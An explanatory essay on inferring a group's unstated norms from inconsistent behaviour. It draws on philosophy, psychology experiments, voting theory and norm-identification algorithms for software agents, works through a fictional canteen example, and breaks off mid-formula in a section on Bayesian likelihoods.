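# Inferring a group's norms when its members behave inconsistently

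## What a group norm is, and why mixed behaviour hides it

Norm identification is the task of inferring the norms already in force in a group, as opposed to designing new ones. Children, migrants and new employees all do it, and software agents now face the task too. The benchmark *SCENE* (2026), for instance, places an AI agent in a group chat where the other participants follow a norm that nobody mentions to it. The agent has to infer the norm from how the others act and how they respond to its mistakes.

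Members of real groups follow their norms only some of the time, which makes those norms much harder to infer. Some members break a norm, some have never heard of it, and some follow a different one. A learner watching such a group has to decide whether to look for the action that occurs most often, the action that most members take, or the standard that members would uphold on reflection.

### Norms and regularities

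A *norm* is a shared standard that classes behaviour as required, forbidden or allowed, and that members of a group expect one another to follow. A *regularity* is a pattern in what members do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to do it. A *violation* is doing what a norm forbids or failing to do what it requires. A *sanction* is an observable reaction to a violation, from a frown to exclusion.

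Regularities and norms can each occur without the other. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would carry on if everyone else stopped, so tooth-brushing is a regularity with no norm behind it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives this example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and contrasts it with the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would then have to repay, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing the catch. An observer would have seen almost no reciprocity, yet a norm of reciprocity explains what they did.

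A learner also cannot deduce the norms from what would be good for the group. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models handle norms, discusses "silly rules" such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which groups enforce vigorously even though they do not affect anyone's material well-being.

### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" often covers both what is common and what is proper. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. The injunctive norm comes close to a norm in the strict sense, while the descriptive norm is a regularity in behaviour. People often do what they approve of, so the two are easy to confuse.

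Their first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage. The researchers either cleaned the floor or scattered handbills, cups and cigarette butts on it. They tucked a handbill under each driver's windscreen wiper and watched from hiding to see who dropped it. Of 139 visitors, 41% of those who found a dirty floor littered, compared with 11% of those who found a clean one. When an accomplice had just drawn attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor, the figures were 54% and 6%. Visitors followed what others seemed to have done, even though Americans generally disapproved of littering.

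A more telling experiment began by accident. One windy day, the scattered litter blew into a line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody else littered after the accomplice dropped a handbill. So the researchers swept the litter into piles on purpose. When visitors saw the accomplice litter, 45% of them littered among scattered rubbish and 18% among the piles. The comparison included only 59 visitors, but it isolates the effect of the sweeping because the amount of litter was the same in both conditions. The piles added evidence that somebody minded, which a learner who only counted pieces of litter would have missed.

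Later work has supported the broad effect of surroundings on littering better than the finer effects. Cialdini and colleagues had found that one conspicuous piece of litter, a watermelon rind, cut littering in a dormitory lobby from 10.7% to 3.6%, supposedly because it drew attention to how clean the rest of the floor was. According to FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, Bergquist and colleagues confirmed in a 2021 replication that the state of the surroundings affects littering, but observed that even a single piece of litter can lead people to litter.

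The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people should do from what that person believes *others* think people should do, and notes that often only the second affects behaviour. In the early 1970s a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Someone who asked each landlord only about other landlords would have inferred a norm that nobody in the sample held to.

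### Hart's critical attitude and Bicchieri's conditional preferences

In "Sovereign and Subject", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but nobody need criticise a cinema-goer who stays at home. A man who keeps his hat on in church commits a fault, and nearly everyone accepts that fault as a good reason to press him to take it off. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules, meaning that at least some members treat the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. He meant an attitude rather than a feeling, since people can accept a rule without any sense of compulsion. They express this attitude by criticising others and themselves and by admitting that the criticism is fair, all of which a learner can hear.

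Hart declined to say how many members must take this attitude, or for how long, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. He allowed for a minority who break the rule and refuse to accept it as a standard for themselves or anyone else, but he required that most of the group repeat the behaviour when the occasion arises.

Bicchieri dropped that requirement. On her definition, a rule R for a type of situation S is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to conform to R on two conditions:

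- they believe that enough of P conforms to R in S (empirical expectations);
- they believe that enough of P expects them to conform, and perhaps also prefers that they do and may sanction them (normative expectations).

These people are conditional followers of the rule. The population *follows* R only if enough of these conditional followers also believe that both conditions hold, so a norm can exist even when hardly anyone acts on it.

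The prisoner's dilemma shows how such preferences produce mixed behaviour. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the money defects whatever the other player does. In Bicchieri's model, a conditional follower of a cooperative norm ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and cooperating alone last, so she does whatever she expects the other player to do. An observer who saw her both cooperate and defect might conclude that she had no standard, when only her expectations had changed.

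Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, argues that accounts such as Bicchieri's, on which norms consist of individual preferences, wrongly treat individuals' attitudes as more basic than the norms themselves. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The choice of definition matters to a learner, who can observe sanctions but not preferences. But Bicchieri holds that a group may leave a social norm wholly unenforced, and a learner who relied on sanctions would miss such a norm. Defining a norm as a shared standard that members expect one another to follow fits her view, because it requires neither majority compliance nor enforcement.

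### Why members of one group act differently

Some members know the norm and break it on purpose. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share an account with an AI chatbot, reports that some users admitted reading others' chats, in some cases reluctantly ("I know I shouldn't, but I looked"). Such an admission is evidence for the norm. Snooping leaves few traces, so the risk of a sanction is low. A learner who suspects deliberate violation can look for concealment, excuses, and better conduct when others are watching.

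The learner has to adjust for ignorance differently. Someone who has never heard of a norm reveals almost nothing about it by ignoring it, so the learner should discount that person's actions until someone has told them about the norm. It is also common for only some people to know a norm. Among the account-sharers, one spouse might think that looking was fine while the other thought it was not.

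Other members cannot comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms concern actions people can control, so a book returned late because the library locked its returns box is not evidence about the norm on late books. The learner should not count such cases.

Someone who accepts a norm may also break it because of a strong contrary desire. Bicchieri expects some opportunistic violations wherever a norm conflicts with self-interest, so the learner needs to know what a member gives up by complying. A violation under heavy temptation is weak evidence against a norm, and compliance that requires a sacrifice is much better evidence for one than compliance that suits the member anyway.

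A group can look inconsistent even when all its members follow their norms perfectly, if the learner pools data from subgroups with different norms. Many norms apply only to certain people, such as leaders or members of one gender, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, includes rules that let only one social group use a certain door or seat. Splitting the data by role or subgroup before estimating any norms keeps these differences from looking like inconsistency.

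Combining observations from different times can also hide a norm. Smoking in public without asking permission was once ordinary and is now unacceptable in many places, so observations from both periods, taken together, would show no clear norm. Hart described confused stages in which nobody can tell whether people are departing from an old rule temporarily or abandoning it. During a transition, the order of the observations matters, and recent ones should count for more.

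Finally, the learner may have misread the scene. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (2025) infers the norms of walking near groups of pedestrians by assuming that people rarely violate them, and attributes apparent violations to honest mistakes or to circumstances the observer cannot see. That may be reasonable on a pavement, but the method fails badly where violations are frequent, because it treats whatever people do often enough as acceptable. It is safer to allow for a small rate of observation error, so that no single odd observation determines the inferred norm.

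### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

One action can have any of these causes, and so a learner does better to adjust its confidence in a norm than to rule the norm in or out. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. Let A and B be two *candidate norms*, meaning possible norms whose probability the learner estimates; B may be the absence of any norm. In odds form the rule reads:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

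The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after the observations. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before them. The second factor is the ratio of the *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of the observed behaviour if A were in force and if B were.

Suppose a visitor to Hart's church thinks it equally likely that a norm requires men to bare their heads (A) and that no norm covers hats (B), so the prior odds are 1. Under B, half the men would go bareheaded anyway. Under A, suppose members let the norm constrain their choice on 60% of occasions, a share called the *compliance rate*. On the other 40%, a man does as he pleases and still goes bareheaded half the time. The chance of a bare head under A is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

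The visitor now sees three bare heads and one hat. If the men choose independently, the likelihood is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under A and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under B. The ratio is about 1.64, so the probability of the norm is 62%. If the compliance rate were 80% instead, the chance of a bare head under A would rise to 0.9, and the probability of the norm after seeing the same four men would be only 54%, because the hat would be stronger evidence against it.

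Assuming perfect compliance is the extreme case. The hat then has a likelihood of zero under A, and no number of bare heads can make the norm plausible again. The basic algorithm in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) has this weakness, because it permanently removes a potential obligation after one violation. The paper adds a version with counters and a threshold to avoid this. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents hold a probability for each norm and can choose to comply with those above a set level.

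### A canteen with mixed habits

In a fictional canteen with 12 regulars, a newcomer watches 100 meals and notes whether each diner returns the tray or leaves it on the table.

| Diners | Number | Meals each | Returns each | Trays returned | Trays left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 4 | 15 | 14 | 56 | 4 |
| Occasional | 8 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| All | 12 | – | – | 64 | 36 |

Diners leave 36 trays behind, and someone rebukes them for 9 of these. When the 12 regulars discuss it later, 9 say that diners should return their trays.

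The newcomer has to work out whether the canteen has a norm that requires diners to return their trays, but has no record of why anyone did what they did. The occasional diners may know of a norm and ignore it, may never have heard of one, or may have trains to catch. They may form a subgroup that sees nothing wrong with leaving a tray, or the canteen may be halfway through a change. The nine rebukes might come from nine people or from one irritable regular.

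## Frequency and majority rules

The newcomer to the canteen could count, but the two obvious ways of counting give opposite answers on the same 100 meals.

Under the *frequency rule*, the learner takes the most common action seen in one type of situation to be the norm. A stricter version infers a norm only if that action makes up at least a set share of the actions seen, say 70%. Neither version requires the learner to know who performed each action.

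The *majority rule* does require the learner to know who did what, because it counts each member once. The learner first works out what each member usually does, meaning on more than half of the occasions. If more than half of the members usually do the same thing, the learner takes that to be the norm. Otherwise the rule identifies no norm. The learner can also apply the rule to statements by asking each member what people should do and counting the answers.

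| Rule | Unit | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Meals | 64 of 100 | Return the tray |
| Majority, on behaviour | Diners, by what they usually do | 8 of 12 | Leave the tray |
| Majority, on statements | Diners, by what they say | 9 of 12 | Return the tray |

The first two rows differ because they count different units. The four frequent diners are a third of the members, but they eat 60 of the 100 meals and return their trays 93% of the time. The eight occasional diners return theirs 20% of the time. Weighting every diner equally would give an average return rate of (4 × 14/15 + 8 × 1/5) / 12, or 44%. Counting meals would also have given 44% if the occasional diners had eaten 15 meals each and still returned 20% of their trays. So the figure of 64% depends partly on who eats in the canteen most often.

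The majority rule also loses information, because a diner who returns 14 of 15 trays counts the same as one who returns 8 of 15. Five meals also give little evidence of what somebody usually does. A diner who returned half of all trays would return one or none out of five about 19% of the time.

A kitchen manager who wants to know how many trays to collect should count meals. For inferring a norm, counting members seems better, because members share the norm and one very active person should not be able to settle it alone. But this gives two-thirds of the vote to the occasional diners, who may never have heard of the norm. The result, "leave the tray", is also a strange norm for a canteen where leaving a tray sometimes earns a rebuke.

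### Counting commands as well as actions

One way to avoid that result is to count what people say to one another as well as what they do. *Normal = Normative?* (Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2009) reports simulations of agents with a module for recognising norms. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013), by three of the same four researchers, describes how an agent with such a module handles each input in stages.

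1. The agent notes who acted or spoke, what action was at issue, and whether the input was a piece of behaviour or a message. A message may be an assertion ("When asked, Paul answers"), a request, a command such as "You must answer when asked", or an evaluation such as "It is impolite not to answer when asked".
2. A command or an evaluation gives the agent a provisional belief that there is a norm. Behaviour, assertions and requests cannot do this by themselves.
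3. The agent now pays closer attention and tallies further inputs about the same action.
4. When the share of the population that complies passes a threshold, the agent adopts the belief and stores it. If nothing more turns up within a fixed time, the agent drops it.

For this agent, a behaviour becomes a norm only if someone commands it and other people's conduct confirms the command. In the canteen, a single rebuke such as "you should take that back" would start the process for returning trays. Leaving trays could never become a norm, however many diners did it, because nobody tells anyone to leave a tray. This improves on both of the plain counting rules.

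The result still depends on what the agent counts. With a threshold of one half, the agent adopts the norm if it counts meals (64%) and rejects it if it counts diners who usually comply (33%). Bradford, in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, had the same problem when he rebuilt a later model by the same group. The original text gives the threshold as the percentage of the compliant population, and he could think of at least four readings, depending on whether the agent uses absolute numbers or shares and whether it looks at one setting or all of them. He chose a fifth, a running total of compliant acts divided by a running total of the agents present. In the canteen, this amounts to counting meals.

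In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the method presupposes an observer who can interpret normative statements and so already has an implicit notion of a norm. A real newcomer may not know why someone is being told off. Their summary of the method is a little unfair, since it makes the more prevalent behaviour the norm, while Campennì and colleagues report that their agents can form norms "irrespective of the most frequent actions". The objection still holds, but its importance depends on the learner. A new employee who speaks the language can tell "you must" from "people do". A learner who doesn't speak it, or whose group never comments on its norms, would never get past the first stage. Cranefield and colleagues assume less, because their learner has to recognise a sanction as a sign of displeasure but doesn't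 have to know what provoked it.

The simulations give only indirect evidence that the method works. *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence* (Andrighetto and Cecconi, 2010) compared agents that recognise norms with agents that merely imitate. When agents moved between social settings, the norm-recognisers settled on a single behaviour and the imitators never did. Bradford suspects that the design helped the norm-recognisers. In the version he rebuilt, each of four settings offers two actions of its own and one available everywhere, and the result seems to depend heavily on that shared action. A newcomer also has to correctly identify a norm that already exists, whereas the simulations show whether a population comes to share a behaviour, which can happen without any member identifying such a norm.

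### When a majority is good evidence

The best argument for counting heads dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an odd number n of people answer it independently, and that each of them is right with the same probability p. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

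where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, the majority does better than any one person, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than one person and approaches certain error.

For norms, p is the chance that a member's action matches what the norm requires. If p = 0.6, the majority's action matches the norm about 75% of the time with 11 members and about 98% of the time with 101. If p = 0.4, it matches only about 25% of the time with 11 members, so the learner would do better to infer that the norm requires the opposite of what the majority does.

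Whether p exceeds one half depends on the compliance rate and on what people do when they ignore the norm. Suppose diners who ignore a tray norm still return their trays 20% of the time. If the compliance rate is 50%, p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it is 25%, p is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. p equals one half at a compliance rate of 37.5%. Below that rate, watching more diners makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer. The theorem therefore supports using majority behavior to infer norms that most people find easy to keep, but counts against using it for demanding norms that few people live up to.

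It also assumes that members act independently, but people who eat together seldom do. Suppose some of the 11 members copy one leader, who is right with probability 0.6, while the rest still decide for themselves with the same accuracy.

| Members who act as one (leader included) | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 6 or more | 60% |

Once six of the 11 members act as one, the other five cannot change the majority, and the group provides no better evidence than the leader alone. Longer chains of copying can spread an early mistake through a whole group. Even without copying, a shared circumstance such as a full tray rack can lead everyone to act the same way. A learner who suspects any of this should count the bloc as roughly one observation and look for members who had no chance to see one another. The nine diners who said that people should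 return their trays spoke in a joint discussion, so they may not be nine independent witnesses.

Jurors try to establish a fact that does not depend on what they think, such as whether the accused was at the scene, but a norm consists partly of what members expect of one another. When nine diners say what they themselves expect, they are helping to form the norm as well as reporting it, and the theorem does not model that. The theorem fits better when each member reports what the group expects, because a member can be mistaken about that. But members may all err in the same direction, as the Oregon landlords did when they underestimated one another's tolerance, and then p can fall below one half for everybody.

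### Majorities on linked norms

Some of a group's norms follow from others, so a learner who settles each one by a separate majority can end up with a set that no one could consistently hold. Suppose three regulars agree that guests must return their trays if and only if regulars must return theirs and guests are under the same rules as regulars, but they disagree about the rest.

| | Regulars must return trays | Guests come under the same rules | Guests must return trays |
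|---|---|---|---|
| Diner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Diner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each diner's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, since the first two imply that guests must return their trays and the third denies it. Starting from this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem in 2002. They considered procedures that accept any consistent combination of individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question. No such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions are linked as they are here.

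To keep the norms consistent, the learner cannot accept the majority answer to all three questions. One option is to count votes on the first two and deduce the third, which makes the guests' duty a norm. Counting votes on the guests' duty directly gives the opposite result. The learner could also raise the threshold above two-thirds. If three answers pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. That member's views are consistent, so the accepted answers are too. In this example, however, every majority is exactly two-thirds, so the stricter threshold yields no norm.

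To decide what to tell a guest, a learner has to find out why the members hold their views, because collecting more votes of the same kind won't resolve this problem. Diner 2 and Diner 3 both deny that guests have a duty, but for opposite reasons, and either might change sides after hearing the other.

### Common acts and rare duties

Neither counting rule distinguishes what members must do from what they tend to do. If 90 of the canteen's 100 meals included coffee, the frequency rule would classify coffee as compulsory, with higher confidence than for returning trays. The majority rule on behaviour would also classify it as compulsory if most diners usually drank it. But people often do what is pleasant, convenient or the only thing on offer without a norm requiring it, so a high count is weaker evidence of a norm for coffee than for a chore such as returning a tray.

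The opposite mistake occurs with duties that seldom come up. Suppose that diners spill something at 4 of the 100 meals and wipe it up 3 times. Wiping up a spill looks like an eccentricity if the learner counts it as happening at 3% of meals, but it follows 75% of spills. The learner should divide by the number of occasions on which the candidate norm applied, which requires defining the norm before counting. Cranefield and colleagues write norms that can include the conditions under which they apply. Their simulated agents travel between points on a map, and a conditional norm might require any agent that reaches one point to go to a particular point next. An agent that never reaches the first point cannot violate this norm.

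Calculating the rate correctly still leaves the newcomer with only four spills to judge from. If there were no norm and diners wiped up half their spills for their own comfort, there would be a 31% chance that they wiped up at least three of the four. For a duty that arises four times in 100 meals, the newcomer must either watch for a long time or rely on something other than counting.

Prohibitions need the same care. Almost every diner spends almost every minute not taking other people's food, so a learner who counted minutes could record thousands of instances of compliance. The informative occasions are those when someone could have taken food and had a reason to, such as when a neighbour goes to answer the phone and leaves half a cake behind.

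### Experiments on inferring "ought" from "is"

People also infer what is right from what is common, and young children do so on very little evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested 48 three-year-olds in each of two experiments. An adult took an object and a makeshift tool out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing the object along with a piece of wood. Some children saw the adult demonstrate it to them deliberately. Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do the same thing, either on purpose or by accident ("Oops!"). A sleeping puppet then woke up and got the same result in a different way. The researchers recorded whether the child protested across four trials.

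In the first experiment, the children protested on average in 1.56 trials after a demonstration, 1.13 after a stranger's deliberate action and 0.38 after an accident. The second experiment used rubbish from a bin bag so that the objects would not seem to have a proper use, and the averages were 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19. Each child had seen each action only once, so the children were responding to whether the action was intended, not to how often it occurred.

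The effect is modest. Only 16 children took part in each condition, and most trials drew no protest at all. The researchers also counted it as protest when a child showed the puppet the first action or told the adult that the puppet did it differently. Some of those children may have thought the puppet had overlooked a better way to act, without thinking it had broken a rule.

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, introduced children aged 4 to 13, and adults, to two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as what they ate. Participants judged an individual who acted like the other group, for instance a Hibble who ate the Glerks' food. The children tended to disapprove, although nobody had told them what Hibbles were supposed to do. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it, according to the University of Michigan's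 *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. Participants of all ages generally accepted a departure from a pattern that belonged to a single individual rather than a group. This is in tension with the three-year-olds' protests over a single action, but these participants were older and were asked for a verdict, whereas Schmidt and colleagues waited for children to object unprompted.

The main result has held up elsewhere. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* used the same invented groups with children and adults in mainland China, and disapproval of non-conformity again declined with age, with some difference among the 4- to 6-year-olds. Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, found a similar tendency for beliefs in three preregistered studies with 303 children and adults.

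It is less clear that the children were inferring norms. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a set of studies with 747 participants, children aged 4 to 9 also said that it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind. Animals have no customs like dress codes or table manners, so "wrong" here may mean something closer to "not a proper example". This fits Tworek and Cimpian's explanation that people tend to account for a regularity by citing something inherent in the things involved. For example, if people think we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, they can easily conclude that giving roses is good. Tworek and Cimpian's five studies, with 629 children and adults, support this account.

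How common a behaviour is also seems to affect adults' judgements, despite their tolerance towards Hibbles. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review, cites a survey of 30 European countries in which adults who rated a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more common also tended to rate it as more justifiable. The causation could run either way, since people may assume that others share their own leniency. Experiments that tell participants how common a behaviour is provide stronger evidence. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that information about what others do changed participants' views of what is right, more so for fairness and conventions than for harm or personal preferences. In newer work with 234 American children aged 6 to 9, *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues described behaviours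 as common or uncommon and again found that this influenced what the children thought people should do.

Children can also distinguish what people usually do from what they should do. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood whose residents behaved either well or badly. They worked out what was usual there, extended it to behaviour they had not seen, and adjusted their own conduct while in that neighbourhood. Their views about how people should behave stayed the same. Inferring these children's norms by counting how often they behaved a certain way would therefore have attributed to them a standard they did not hold.

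When members infer what people should do from what most people do, they can make the frequency rule correct. If newcomers to the canteen see most diners return their trays, conclude that everyone should, and start to frown at those who don't, the habit becomes a norm. The same process works for leaving trays, which is mostly what newcomers who eat with the occasional diners will see.

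## Inferring norms from violations, sanctions and avoided actions

A learner who only counts trays gives the nine that drew a rebuke the same weight as the 27 that drew no comment. This ignores evidence, because bystanders can learn what a group finds acceptable from seeing a sanction, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*.

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems, in which software agents share an environment and its norms, have developed methods for inferring norms from such evidence. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) start from sanctions and work back to the actions that provoked them. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi look for actions that nobody takes even though they would serve the agents' goals. Cranefield and colleagues use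 Bayes' rule to combine both kinds of evidence. Of the three methods, only this last one was designed for groups in which compliance and violation are both common.

### Mining the events before a sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that the learner can recognise a sanction, such as a yell or a disapproving shake of the head, without knowing what it was for. The learner then proceeds in five steps.

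1. It keeps a record of recent events.
2. Whenever one agent sanctions another, it extracts the last few events that involved the two of them. Call this an episode.
3. It finds the actions, and sequences of actions, that occur in at least a set share of the episodes. These become candidate prohibitions.
4. It asks another agent whether a candidate really is a norm, and adopts it if the answer is yes.
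5. It repeats the process at intervals and drops any norm that sanctions no longer support.

Step 3 is a form of association rule mining, which retailers use to find products that are often bought together, such as nappies and beer. The learner builds long sequences from shorter ones that have already passed the threshold, which saves work because a sequence can't be more common than its parts. It also considers repeated actions, since a group might tolerate one piece of litter but punish the second.

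The main example is a park where agents eat, litter and move about. The learner has ten episodes of three events each. Eating and littering occur in all ten, and moving in four. At a 50% threshold, the candidates are eating, littering, eating followed by littering (ten episodes) and littering followed by eating (five). Raising the threshold to 100% removes only the last. No threshold can separate littering from eating, because both came before every sanction, so the learner has to ask somebody.

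Part of the problem is that the learner looks only at episodes that ended in a sanction. In the canteen, all nine rebuked diners had eaten, and about eight of them would have had coffee if 90% of diners drink it. Eating and drinking coffee would therefore pass a 50% threshold along with leaving the tray. It helps to calculate instead how often a rebuke followed each action. Diners who left their trays were rebuked 9 times out of 36, and those who returned them were never rebuked. Coffee drinkers were rebuked about 8 times out of 90. This comparison singles out leaving a tray, but the learner can make it only if it also records the meals that ended without a rebuke.

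The same group's method for obligations does use such records, because people who break an obligation are sanctioned for something they didn't do. If a waiter scolds customers who don't tip, the learner first finds what usually precedes the scolding, such as paying and then leaving. It then looks for longer sequences containing those events in the visits that ended without a sanction. If it keeps finding "pay, tip, leave", tipping becomes a candidate obligation.

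Asking other agents makes the method much faster. In one simulation, four of the 100 agents punished littering. When learners could ask only a punisher, all the agents had identified the norm by iteration 91. When they could ask anyone who had already identified it, this took only seven iterations. Most of the speed came from second-hand reports, so this result is weak evidence of how well the mining works on its own. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that the informant might also lie. They suggest that a learner could instead test a candidate norm by breaking it and seeing what happens.

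The method also depends on sanctions being visible and prompt. The learner's record does not include a speeding ticket that arrives two days later or a private decision to think less of someone. *Reading the Room* notes that people often express disapproval through silence or avoidance. A learner may not recognise these as sanctions.

### Why compliance starves the method

In another simulation, 50 agents and their punishers moved between four parks. When the last punishers left one park, around iterations 440 and 463, the norms against eating and littering faded there and had disappeared by iteration 560. Some agents had moved away, newcomers had no sanctions to learn from, and those who remained dropped the norms when they checked them again.

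When sanctions stop, the learner can't tell whether people have stopped caring about the norm or everyone is complying with it. Dropping the norm is right only in the first case. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention in a footnote that full compliance can end sanctions, but they leave this out of their model.

High compliance makes sanctions very rare even before they stop altogether. Suppose that diners in a canteen comply with a norm of returning their trays at 99% of meals, that they return half their trays anyway when they ignore the norm, and that a quarter of violations earn a rebuke. Diners would then leave a tray at one meal in 200, and the learner would see a rebuke at one meal in 800. It would need several rebukes to find a pattern, so it might watch thousands of meals before it identified the norm.

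### Looking for what everyone avoids

Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method for groups in which people comply. It doesn't need sanctions, but the learner has to know what plans are available. They represent these plans as a hierarchy of tasks, in which "travel to Paris" breaks down into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and flying, each of which may break down further. The learner works up the hierarchy from the actions it observes to the goal they serve, then back down to the other ways of reaching that goal.

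One of their examples is a norm that forbids travellers from passing through London. The routes from Aberdeen to Paris go through London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and the learner sees someone fly via Amsterdam. Assuming perfect compliance, it can conclude that passing through Amsterdam isn't forbidden and that passing through London or Dublin isn't required. London and Dublin might be forbidden, since the traveller could have used them and didn't. Amsterdam might be obligatory. When the next traveller goes via Dublin, the learner rules out an obligation to use Amsterdam and a prohibition on Dublin. If nobody uses London in many more observed trips, a prohibition on London becomes the likely explanation.

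But if a single traveller changes planes in London, the learner drops that prohibition for good. So the longer it observes a group whose members sometimes break its norms, the more of the group's real norms it loses.

The version that tolerates violations counts the trips that fit each candidate norm and the trips that don't. A candidate survives if the first count divided by the second exceeds a threshold. If both an obligation and a prohibition on the same thing survive, the learner discards both. As printed, the algorithm never increases the second count for an obligation, so anything that anyone does even once passes as a potential obligation.

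With that corrected, the learner's conclusion about the canteen depends heavily on the threshold. Each diner wants to finish lunch and leave, and the two plans differ only in whether the diner returns the tray. The ratio for "diners must return their trays" is 64/36, or 1.78, and the ratio for "diners must not return their trays" is 36/64, or 0.56. At a threshold of 1, the learner infers the obligation. At a threshold of 2, it infers nothing. At 0.5, the obligation and the prohibition both pass and cancel out, so it again infers nothing.

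People also avoid things for reasons other than norms. If flights through London were more expensive, travellers might avoid them as consistently as if a norm forbade them. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that differences in cost can produce false positives, and they leave the problem to future work. They also mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network. The method found the forbidden and compulsory places when all the drivers complied, but with only a few trips to learn from, it also inferred many false obligations.

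### A likelihood that allows for violations

Cranefield and colleagues keep the idea of comparing a person's behaviour with the available alternatives, but they no longer let one violation settle the matter. They assume that each person first decides whether to let the norm constrain the choice. Someone who does picks at random from the plans that comply. Someone who doesn't picks at random from all the plans that reach the goal. If c is the compliance rate and all plans are equally attractive, the likelihood of an observed piece of behaviour o is

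P(o | norm) = c × (compliant plans containing o / all compliant plans) + (1 − c) × (plans containing o / all plans)

The first term describes norm-guided choice and the second unconstrained choice. If there is no norm, only the second fraction remains, without the factor (1 − c). If some plans are more attractive than others, the learner replaces the counts with weights.

For example, suppose four routes lead to a destination, a candidate norm forbids two of them, and c is 0.7. The probability of seeing someone take a particular permitted route is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.425 under the norm and 0.25 without it, so this observation multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.7. The probability of seeing someone take a particular forbidden route is 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 under the norm, so that observation multiplies the odds by 0.3. One violation is therefore substantial evidence against the norm, but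 a few compliant trips can outweigh it.

The formula also shows why some norms are much harder to detect. If the norm forbids only one route out of ten, a compliant trip multiplies the odds by 1.08, because most people would have avoided that route anyway. Starting from even odds, the learner needs about 31 compliant trips in a row to reach 10 to 1. If the norm forbids half the routes, the learner needs only five.

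A second likelihood can be calculated from sanctions. Let s be the probability that someone both notices a violation and sanctions it. Let u be the probability that an unjustified punishment follows any given step, perhaps because the punisher is malicious or enforcing a personal value. The likelihoods for each step in the observed behaviour are as follows.

| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
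| The step violates the candidate norm | u + (1 − u) × s | (1 − u) × (1 − s) |
| The step does not violate it | u | 1 − u |

Without the error term u, a rebuke would be impossible in a group with no norms, so a single bad-tempered remark would prove that some norm existed. A rebuke for an innocent act would also eliminate every candidate that didn't forbid the act.

The learner starts each candidate at the same prior odds against the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each observation, it multiplies those odds by two ratios:

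new odds = old odds × [P(sanctions | norm) / P(sanctions | no norm)] × [P(behaviour | norm) / P(behaviour | no norm)]

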